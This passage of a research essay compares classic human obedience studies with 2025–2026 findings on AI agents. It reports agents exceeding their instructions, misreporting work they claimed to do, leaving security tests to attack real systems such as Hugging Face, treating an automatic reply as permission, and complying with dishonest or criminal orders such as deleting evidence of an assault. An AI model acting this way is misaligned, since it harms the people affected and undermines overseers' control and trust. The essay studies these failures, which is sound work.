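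Kaposi puts more weight on what the experimenter didn't say. The experimenter rarely objected when participants skipped steps or shouted questions over the screams. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that this silence showed participants that the memory test no longer mattered, while the pressure to give shocks remained. They compare the result to *coercive control*, which in research on domestic abuse means domination that doesn't depend on open threats.

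The prods provide one way to compare these accounts, because a direct order should have worked best if participants were mere instruments. Only the fourth prod is clearly an order, and *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) points out that participants refused nearly every time they heard it. In Burger's replication, they refused every time. Anyone who reached the fourth prod had already resisted three others, so they may have already made up their minds. However, the paper cites another study that gave different prods to different people, and the fourth was still the least effective.

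The Polish researchers defend Milgram on this point. They argue that a polite request from an authority can work as an order, and that the fourth prod failed because it contradicted a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. In an essay published by the Open University, Kaposi gives an example of how little politeness may matter. After a long silence from the learner, a participant asks whether he is all right. The experimenter answers "Please continue", and the participant announces 420 volts and presses the switch. Kaposi interprets the experimenter's reply as a way to brush the question aside.

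Participants' views about responsibility fit the agentic state only loosely. When Milgram asked them afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more of it than they gave themselves. They may have judged differently once the session was over than they had with a hand on the switch. (Whether the law excuses someone who acted under orders is a separate matter.)

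The evidence on engaged followership is mixed. Haslam, Reicher and Millard had 14 professional actors go through the experiment in character, and those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. But the sample was tiny, and actors playing a role may not react as they would in real life. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, Le and Caspar (2026) tested the idea with real shocks and found that people who identified strongly with the experimenter disobeyed about as often as people who didn't. The Polish researchers also cite an experiment in which participants obeyed just as readily when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. A defender of the theory could reply that people may identify with a company's project too, but that would make the theory hard to disprove.

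The tapes fit neither older account well. Someone absorbed in carrying out instructions well wouldn't break the procedure in nearly half of their shock sequences, and someone devoted to science wouldn't ruin the memory test by reading questions nobody could hear. Stress may explain some of these violations, since people can botch a task they care about. Kaposi's own account is also incomplete, because the experimenter seldom corrected anyone, so his silence can't by itself explain why some participants stopped and others didn't. Having the experimenter step in at every violation would directly test Kaposi's account, since obedience should change if he is right.

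A simpler explanation is that many participants dreaded a confrontation. Milgram thought they were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they stopped in front of the experimenter. According to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, an average of 11% of participants obeyed to the end in versions where they could stop without a confrontation, and 55% in versions where they couldn't. This explanation fits the drop in obedience when the experimenter left the room and when two colleagues had already refused. It works less well for the version in which participants held the learner's hand on the plate, because they faced the same experimenter but obeyed far less often. Fear of confrontation probably led many participants to continue, but the learner's closeness also affected whether they obeyed.

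### Nurses and a dangerous dose

Unlike Milgram's participants, nurses work in a familiar setting, have professional rules to fall back on, and are trained to recognize a dangerous dose. In a study published in 1966 by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a caller posing as a doctor used the same script to tell each of 22 nurses on duty to give a patient an overdose of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually fake. Twenty-one of them began to comply.

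As with Milgram's experiment, people's predictions were quite different from the result. According to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, nurses who only read about the situation expected few nurses to obey, as did several of the investigators.

About half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The study therefore mixes two failures: some nurses went ahead despite seeing the danger, and others never noticed it, so they had no decision to make about refusing. Encouraging staff to speak up would help only the first group. The second group needs a reason to look at the label, or a system that flags the dose.

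S. G. Rank and C. K. Jacobson repeated the study in 1977, but used Valium, a drug that nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to their colleagues. According to *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards from Get Revising, 2 of the 18 nurses obeyed. Compliance fell from 95% to 11%, a difference much too large to blame on small samples.

Rank and Jacobson changed both the nurses' familiarity with the drug and their chance to discuss the order, so their result can't show how much each contributed. A hospital manager would want to know, because teaching nurses about drugs and making sure nobody works alone are separate policies with different costs. JoVE attributes the result to the chance to discuss the order. Milgram's results support that explanation, since few people continued once two others had refused. But familiarity surely mattered too, because a nurse who has never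 heard of a drug can't easily tell a colleague why the dose looks wrong.

JoVE also cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, in which nurses who refused doctors' orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. This fits Milgram's idea that obedient people hand responsibility to someone else, though refusing may itself make a nurse feel more responsible.

### When refusing is the mistake

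An agent can also fail by not carrying out a legitimate order. An official who is told to pay benefit claims within ten days, but dislikes the policy, can resist without openly refusing. They can leave the claims at the bottom of the pile, ask for documents nobody needs or apply the rule only to the easiest cases. The minister would know there was a problem if the official refused openly, but can't easily tell whether slow work is due to disagreement or a shortage of staff.

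Milgram's obedient participants often failed to read out the correct answer after each shock, as the experimenter had told them to, though perhaps they didn't mean to disobey. This instruction was harmless and even useful to the learner. The experimenter sat nearby and heard them skip it, but usually let it pass. A principal who checks only the most visible part of an order may never find out that the agent has stopped doing the rest.

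Asking for confirmation is safer than silently obeying or silently refusing, but it takes time. Suppose doctors give a nurse 1,000 orders, 10 of them wrongful. The nurse questions nine of the wrongful orders and about 50 (5%) of the 990 legitimate ones, so about 85% of the queries concern orders that were fine. If each query takes two minutes, the nurse and the doctors spend about two hours on the phone to stop nine wrongful orders. That is time well spent if the orders are for dangerous doses, but doctors who are interrupted mostly about legitimate orders may start to discourage the calls. The nurse may then stop asking and carry out the dangerous orders too.

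## How often do AI agents fail to do what they were told?

The air traffic studies counted how often pilots got a short order wrong. Researchers rarely test AI agents that way. They usually give an agent a whole task, such as changing a customer's flight, and record whether it succeeds. A failure can therefore mean that the agent misunderstood the order, or that it understood but lacked the skill. Some researchers also count how often agents do things nobody asked for. In tests where agents did harmless coding tasks without anyone approving each step, this happened in 0.2% to 46% of runs. The rate depended on the product, how precise the order was and how readily the agent stopped to ask.

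### The same task, run again

An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so an agent that gets the same order twice may succeed once and fail once. An average success rate doesn't show how often this happens. For example, two agents could each average 90%, one because it has a 0.9 chance of success on every task, and the other because it always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

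Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a measure called *outcome consistency*:

C = (1/T) × [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2p_T − 1)²]

T is the number of tasks, and each p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. The team corrected this calculation after readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint, so figures from that version may differ.

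A second measure, *pass^k*, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |
| pass^5 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.9 |

Once a principal knows which task the predictable agent can't do, they can give that task to a person and stop checking the agent's other work, whereas they would have to check everything the erratic agent does.

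To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a pass^3 of 0.4 on that task, because four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A buyer who has seen an agent do a job once therefore can't assume it will do the job every time.

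Real agents seem to fall between the erratic agent and the predictable one. In a separate set of three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent had an average success rate of 57.6%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded in all three runs on 19% of tasks (0.576³), but it did so on 45.4%. It nearly always succeeded on some tasks and nearly always failed on others, so a principal can learn a good deal from testing about which jobs to hand over.

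Randomness in the choice of words explains only part of the variation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed that randomness, two smaller models became more reliable and a third became less so. Changing only the look of the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%.

### Two years of progress

Agents have become much better at completing tasks. To find out whether they had also become more reliable, Rabanser and colleagues scored them on four dimensions. *Consistency* includes the measure above. *Robustness* is how well an agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests. *Predictability* is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety*, which they define narrowly, combines how often an agent breaks a constraint with how serious the breach is.

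The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They ran every task five times. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The researchers used only 26 of its original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the marking key.

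Over those 24 months, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded, which is a problem for anyone who gives orders in ordinary language.

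The newest models did break constraints much less often than older ones, and serious breaches were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common breach. The models also became better *calibrated*, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user find its failures, for example by reporting 80% confidence on every task and succeeding on 80% of them. On GAIA, agents did not get noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest models got worse.

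Running each task only five times also tends to overstate an agent's consistency. An agent with a true 0.9 chance of succeeding at every task would score about 0.71 for consistency on average, rather than its true 0.64, because it would happen to succeed in all five runs of many tasks. The team also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark and relied on an LLM to judge the breaches. Their evidence shows that an accurate agent isn't necessarily reliable, but it doesn't show how reliable an agent would be in a hospital or a bank.

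### Why long tasks fail more often

Small error rates add up over many steps, as in human reliability analysis. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, and one wrong step ruins the result, the task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. It calls this length the agent's 50% *time horizon*. Ord found that a very simple model fitted the data well: an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. If t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon,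 then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like a half-life. Each additional stretch of work of that length halves the chance of success. A principal who needs better than even odds must therefore give the agent tasks much shorter than the horizon.

| Success rate required | Longest task, as a share of h | If h is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
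| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | about 5 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | about 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | about 14 minutes |

In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes Ord's model predicts for the latter. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The table's last column therefore illustrates Ord's model and is not a forecast for Mythos, since a curve fitted to 2025 agents may not hold at that length. The hours describe how long a person would need on well-defined tasks with clear scoring. Sixteen hours of office work, with its half-finished files and unstated preferences,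 may be much harder.

People's success rates in METR's data fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant chance of failure would predict. One explanation is that people notice their mistakes and go back. Another is that the data mix people of different ability. For example, the data could include two workers who each have a constant chance of failure, one who succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and one who succeeds on half of four-hour tasks. Their average success rate would be 67% on one-hour tasks and 28% on four-hour tasks. A single worker with a constant chance of failure who succeeded on 67% of one-hour tasks would succeed on only 20% of four-hour tasks. The pair does better because the stronger worker keeps the average up, even though neither corrects mistakes.

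### Errors that stay in place

Long tasks would be less of a problem if agents did correct their mistakes. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents do this. The researchers collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own during ordinary tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They then restored the situation just after each error and let 12 models carry on from there. To recover completely, an agent had to undo the error, leave other data intact and finish the task. Where there was a simulated user, the agent also had to tell them about the error.

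The best model managed this in 16% of cases without help and 27% with repair instructions. Those figures understate its ability, because the total includes 15 errors that nobody could have undone and 57 for which the researchers could not establish whether a fix existed. With repair instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 13 of 18 customer service errors that had a known fix. But somebody has to discover an error before they can write those instructions. In one set of tasks, telling the agents only that they had made an error, or where it was, made almost no difference.

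Success rates miss many of these failures. In a group of tasks involving personal apps, 84 of the resumed runs passed the ordinary completion test, but 40 of those still contained the original error. Some had left a duplicate payment in place.

Many models in this experiment had to notice an error that another model had made, which may be harder than noticing their own. Dokme and colleagues also chose the errors for variety, so their study shows how agents deal with errors but not how often they make them.

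### Vague orders and invented details

Some failures happen because the person giving the instructions leaves out details that matter. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in all three runs on 57.6% of them, up from 45.4%. Claude rose from 61.2% to 67.3%, while Kimi, a Chinese model, gained only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers took the clarifications from the program that marked the tasks, so the instructions told the agents what the program checked. People giving ordinary instructions don't have such a program to copy from and may not know in advance which details matter.

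In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which kind of vagueness in instructions does the most harm. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks for software systems, based on real incidents and the documented behaviour of tools, and worded each one in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object and how much damage a mistake could do, while the system and the correct action stayed the same within each task. Five combinations of agent and model, most with small models, attempted every version without anyone approving their commands.

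Agents' performance fell most when orders were vague about the object. When an order named one specific item and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% when a phrase such as "the old one" fitted several items. Vagueness about the action lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Agents also invent details that the order leaves out. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, tested nine models that hospitals could run on their own computers, using requests to 157 medical and biological research tools. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the models' instructions to the tools contained at least one value the user hadn't supplied, usually a setting or a file location. When a request lacked something essential, the models invented it in up to 62.1% of cases, and even the most accurate model did so in 27.6%. These errors are hard to notice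 because an analysis with an invented setting still runs and produces a plausible result. Tzanis and Klontzas were promoting a rival method that can't invent values, and they didn't test the largest commercial models, which may do better.

A human assistant can also guess when a form is incomplete, but most people know when they are guessing, and a blank box gives them an obvious reason to ask.

### Knowing when to ask

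Models often recognise that they should check with the user, at least when asked directly. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead, check with the user or refuse. The models then had to carry out 48 of the same tasks themselves, and could question the user at any time. All ten chose to check less often when acting than when judging. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

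The comparison changes several things at once. In the acting version, the models had to think of the action themselves, and the instructions didn't mention permission. Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference caused the drop. Either way, an agent's answer to "would you check with me before deleting this?" is weak evidence of what it will do. Milgram found a similar gap in people, who predicted far less obedience than he observed.

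Ji and colleagues found that how often an agent asks a question depends on both the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool, but in 10.5% in a different one. Agents asked more often when the object of the instruction was unclear. But they went ahead about as often when a mistake would be severe (64.0% of runs) as when the risk was low (65.5%). Most people would want an agent to take more care over a live customer database than over a test copy.

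In Pochampally's judging test, by contrast, every model became less willing to act when the action was irreversible. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern of agents being more cautious when commenting on an action than when carrying it out.

How often an agent should ask before acting is partly a matter of taste. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79 of the 156. The models went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have gone ahead. Written rules remove most of the difficulty. When a policy stated exactly what needed approval, three models made the right choice 97.3% to 100% of the time. A principal who can write such a policy should, though it will cover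 only the situations they thought of.

### Doing more than the order allowed

An agent that guesses instead of asking may change things the order didn't cover. Qu and colleagues, whose folder of five files was the earlier example of this, ran about 7,500 tests on four coding products. *SNARE* (2026) describes another 10,000 runs with 20 combinations of agent and model.

| Study | What the figure covers | Exceeded instructions |
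|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | A product that stops to ask before continuing | 0.2–4.5% |
| Qu and colleagues | Three products that act more freely | 5.4–27.7% |
| *SNARE* | All combinations together | 19.5% |
| Ji and colleagues | All runs | 27.0–46.3% |
| Ji and colleagues | Only runs in which the agent acted | 55.8–67.8% |

The last two rows come from the same runs. The abstract of *Coding Agents Are Guessing* presents the higher range as a share of all runs, but the results section shows that this range excludes every run in which the agent asked a question or otherwise held back. The lower range is the better guide to how often an order will end in an unwanted change, while the higher range describes how risky it is to let the agent proceed.

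These rates don't describe ordinary work. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a reckless agent would set off more of its traps than a careful one, and the *SNARE* scenarios were also built to bring out reckless behaviour. Ji and colleagues made most of their orders vague on purpose. Many real requests are clear and put nothing easily damaged within the agent's reach. Ji and colleagues also did not give their orders to human engineers, so we can't say whether people would have overstepped less.

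The comparisons within each study are more useful. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in. A principal may therefore reduce the risk more by choosing software that asks before acting than by choosing a better model. The type of task also matters. In most of Ji and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to change one separate item, and it went too far in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the category. In two categories where the systems were shared, it went too far in 60% and 77% of runs. For example, an agent told to silence one alarm may change the setting for all of them.

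*DelegationBench* cites another benchmark, still under review, in which agents went beyond their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure to finish than when an attacker had planted instructions.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 6,623 complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. Of these, 13.0% were about agents ignoring an explicit instruction, 11.5% about departing from an agreed plan, and 7.5% about going beyond the task. Another 10.3% were about agents misreporting what they had done, for example by claiming to have updated a file they hadn't touched.

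These are shares of complaints, not error rates, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. They are also a poor guide to which failures are common. When Mittal and colleagues described each type of failure to 73 experienced users, the types that most users recognised were not the ones that Reddit users complained about most. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of complaints to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, while complaints about agents that wasted time or money rose. Agents may have become better at following orders, or users may have started giving them longer jobs that fail in other ways.

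### Agents that left their tests

The most serious known cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions in 2026 came from security tests, in which companies and governments ask agents to attack computer systems to find out how capable the agents are. These instructions cover only certain practice targets.

In July 2026 agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had obtained answers to the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents at work had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The resulting 58% is not a reliable failure rate, because the agents had been exchanging messages. Their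 decisions were not independent, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security test runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. The models could reach those organisations only when somebody had set up the test environment wrongly, which presumably wasn't the case in most runs. The error rate should count only the runs where the models had access, so it is probably higher than one in 47,000.

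The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave three OpenAI models a security task in a simulation that touched no real systems. AISI deliberately gave the models an opportunity to go outside the task's scope and tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

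AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the rates reflect the model's tendencies rather than what customers would see. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, AISI had also given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made it more likely to take the forbidden route. The model may also have behaved differently if it suspected it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main weakness of its results.

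Clearer orders helped but did not prevent every failure. According to Help Net Security, AISI reworded the order to restrict the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on an outside target. This seems to conflict with Pochampally's finding that models follow written rules almost perfectly, but his rules governed short, simple decisions, and the models had nothing to gain by breaking them. In AISI's test, the permitted routes had already failed. The railway workers who couldn't both follow every rule and finish on time faced a similar conflict, although their rule-breaking kept the trains running.

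GPT-6 Astra was also the only one of the three that asked for permission. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is therefore a safeguard only if someone considers the request and answers it, and a manager who replies "use your judgement" every time is letting the agent set its own limits.

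OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards on requests for high-risk help with cyberattacks, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards limit what customers can order, but a customer would still need a test like AISI's to learn how often the new model exceeds a legitimate order.

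## Do AI systems obey wrongful orders more readily than people?

An AI agent that follows its instructions exactly can still do harm if the instructions are wrongful. In a large study that gave people and LLMs the same orders, the LLMs carried out about 60% to 95% of the fully dishonest ones, compared with about 25% to 40% for people. But those models date from 2023 and 2024, and in a more recent test, some models obeyed a criminal order every time while others never did.

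### Lying about a die

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured dishonesty with a game. Players saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each number, earning one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls. Reporting them honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

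In the first of four studies, 597 people played in one of four ways. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had a simple computer program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| How people reported | What counted as honest | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Reporting every roll as seen | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | Rules that repeat the roll | about 75% |
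| Chose example data to train the program | The accurate set out of three | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | "Maximize accuracy", one of seven settings | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine than when they had to spell out the lie, for example by writing a rule that turns every 1 into a 6. Someone writing such a rule can hardly miss what they are doing.

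The 15% figure may understate how honest people were, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. People who turned the dial at random would have scored about 14%. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the dial's labels and when they compared the numbers reported, so the scoring probably doesn't fully explain the result. In a second study of 801 people, about half of those who could choose whether to delegate did so, and their honesty fell in much the same way.

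### The same orders for people and models

The program in those studies always followed its instructions, so the results describe only the principals' dishonesty. In the third study, 390 new principals each wrote two orders in their own words, one for a person and one for a chatbot. By the principals' own account, about a quarter of these orders asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between orders for people and orders for chatbots.

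Another 975 people acted as human agents, each carrying out four orders. On one order, chosen at random, they earned 5 cents for every roll they reported as the principal wanted, so refusing to lie cost them money, but always less than 50 cents. The researchers gave the same orders to OpenAI's GPT-4, and later tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. They also gave people some orders meant for machines, and machines some orders meant for people, without telling the agents. The results held, so the wording of the orders doesn't explain the difference between the agents.

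Human and AI agents both nearly always followed orders to report honestly. When ordered to cheat fully, about half of the human agents reported honestly and roughly 40% complied. Llama complied with 79% of such orders and the other three models with 98%.

Lying about a die roll costs only the researchers money, but lying in the fourth study took money from the Red Cross. Participants earned an income by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared it and paid 35% of the declared amount to the charity as a tax. Some principals ordered their agents to declare nothing.

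| What the agent did when told to declare nothing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

The models complied in full more than twice as often as people did, but the two groups were equally likely to declare all the income. If declaring only part of it counts as wrongful compliance, the rate is therefore 65% for both. Some people may have declared part of the income as a compromise, and others may have misread a vague order. The die game shows a clearer difference, because about half of the people refused to lie at all, while almost none of the models refused, apart from Llama.

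The human agents could also refuse easily. They were at home, the order came from a stranger, and they stood to lose a few cents. Milgram's participants had an experimenter in the room, and in his first published study 65% of them gave the maximum shock. An employee whose manager can dismiss them may be closer to Milgram's participants, so companies shouldn't assume their staff would refuse 60% or more of dishonest orders.

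### Adding a warning to the order

Köbis and colleagues then tested guardrails, each a sentence added to the model's instructions. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, another was a statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, and a third was an outright ban on misreporting it. They placed each sentence either in the *system prompt*, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the principal's order.

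An outright ban at the end of the order worked best. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations, but the three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless they received that ban. In the tax task, the milder sentences also worked for every model except Llama when they came at the end of the order. The specific reminder had no detectable effect in that task when it was in the system prompt.

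This is a problem for operators of AI services. A customer who wants to evade tax won't add a sentence forbidding it, so the operator's software has to add one. The operator must then foresee each kind of wrongdoing and write a ban for it. One general rule in the system prompt would cover them all if models followed it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models. Their results may differ, because many of them reason at length before answering, which none of the four did. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest, and that longer reasoning increased the effect. But reasoning models are still susceptible to social pressure, which raised compliance among three of them from 35.3% to 51.3% in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026).

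### Models in Milgram's experiment

Two teams have put models in the role of Milgram's "teacher" and reached very different results. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Fixed scripts supplied the experimenter's and learner's lines. The shock machine had 12 buttons, and each time the experimenter asked for a shock, the model had to begin its answer with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE". If the model refused, the experimenter responded with up to five increasingly insistent prompts.

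In the version closest to Milgram's experiment, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 runs (about 20%), well below the rate for his participants. The abstract says most models "reached or approached the final shock level", but that describes each model's worst run better than its typical one. Three fairly small models gave 63 of the 65 final shocks. Kimi-K2.5 never gave one in 240 runs across all versions of the test.

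The software around the model affected how often it obeyed. In some versions of the experiment, Pihlakas and Dagohoy deleted the model's comments from the conversation and kept only the record of what it had pressed or refused. Developers sometimes shorten conversations this way to save money. The number of runs in which the model gave the final shock rose from 65 to 105 out of 330, and for DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 0 to 18 out of 30. One explanation is that the models could no longer see the doubts they had expressed earlier.

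Software can also discard a refusal. Some models seem to have refused in their own words without starting with "REFUSE". The software rejected those answers as badly formed and prompted the model again, and the model sometimes complied the second time. In the version closest to Milgram's, about four in ten answers from two OpenAI models were badly formed, but Pihlakas and Dagohoy have not confirmed how many of these were refusals. A principal who gives orders through software needs to make sure that an AI agent's objection counts even when it isn't in the required format.

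A University of Haifa team including Ziv Ben-Zion ran a similar experiment 80 times with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Kimi. Ben-Zion said in an interview with Calcalist (*The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*) that the models went all the way to 450 volts in 79% of runs. When the team asked afterwards, the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones. The interview doesn't break down the results by model, which makes the figure hard to check.

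Kimi took part in both experiments. If the Haifa team ran each model 20 times, Kimi must have given the final shock in some runs, because the other three models could account for at most 60 of the roughly 63 runs that ended in it. The two teams may have used different versions of Kimi. Their instructions also differed, because the Haifa team told any model that refused on the grounds that it was an AI to imagine that it was human, which asks the model to play a part. Milgram's experiment is so famous that the models' training text almost certainly includes it, and a model that recognises the story may continue it the way it usually goes.

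### Orders from doctors and bosses

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* studies a setting closer to everyday work. It reports about 10 million tests in which 20 models chose between safe and unsafe clinical decisions. Some orders came with no pressure, and others came with one of six kinds of pressure, such as an appeal to authority or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. The models gave a harmful answer in 11.7% of the tests.

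That average is lower than the rate a hospital should expect from models without added safeguards. Judging by the averages, about three-quarters of the tests included a short reminder to check the order or ask for help if it seemed unsafe. Without the reminder, the rate was 16.6%. The rate also depended heavily on the type of case.

| Type of case | Harmful answers without the reminder | With the reminder |
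|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Real discharge recommendations, altered to include an unsafe request | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The reminder helped most where the models did worst, though they still gave a harmful answer to about a quarter of the altered recommendations. Not all of these answers are obedience, since models also gave some harmful answers when nobody applied pressure, and those may be ordinary medical errors. The study didn't test doctors or nurses on the same cases. In the two hospital experiments described earlier, 95% and 11% of nurses obeyed a dangerous order. The models' overall rate of 11.7% is close to the lower figure.

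A model's role can also pressure it to obey. Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models follow harmful requests more readily when they have lower status in a simulated conversation. According to Shafaqna's *AI chatbots mirror human power biases, study finds*, which seems to describe the same research, larger commercial models could partly suppress such effects when the researchers told them to, but smaller and open models mostly couldn't. Since companies usually give AI agents the role of an assistant, tests that assign no role may understate how readily those agents obey.

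### An order to destroy evidence

Most of the orders so far were dishonest or dangerous but not obviously criminal. In *I must delete the evidence*, a paper from McGill University, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models on a plainly criminal order. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and keep the company profitable. An employee wrote that he had found evidence of fraud and would tell the authorities. He later wrote that he was stuck and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model that he had taken care of the employee "permanently" and ordered it to delete the man's messages.

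The models deleted messages in 105 of 160 runs. In 85 of those, they first wrote out reasoning that mentioned the fraud or the violence, so most of the compliance can't be explained by a failure to notice the crime. Seven models obeyed in all ten of their runs and four never obeyed. In 16 runs, the model tried to get help for the employee, and ten of those runs were GPT-5.2's.

Small changes in the story could change whether a model obeyed. GPT-4.1 obeyed all ten times, but in earlier trials it had refused when the chief executive spoke openly of murder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all ten times, but it had sometimes obeyed when Rivasseau weakened the evidence of harm, for instance by removing the word "bleeding". He had also developed the scenario on a model that obeyed, and then added a detail that made the reason for deleting messages clearer. The 66% overall rate therefore applies to this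 scenario, and the rate for criminal orders in general could be much higher or lower.

### Do the models think it is real?

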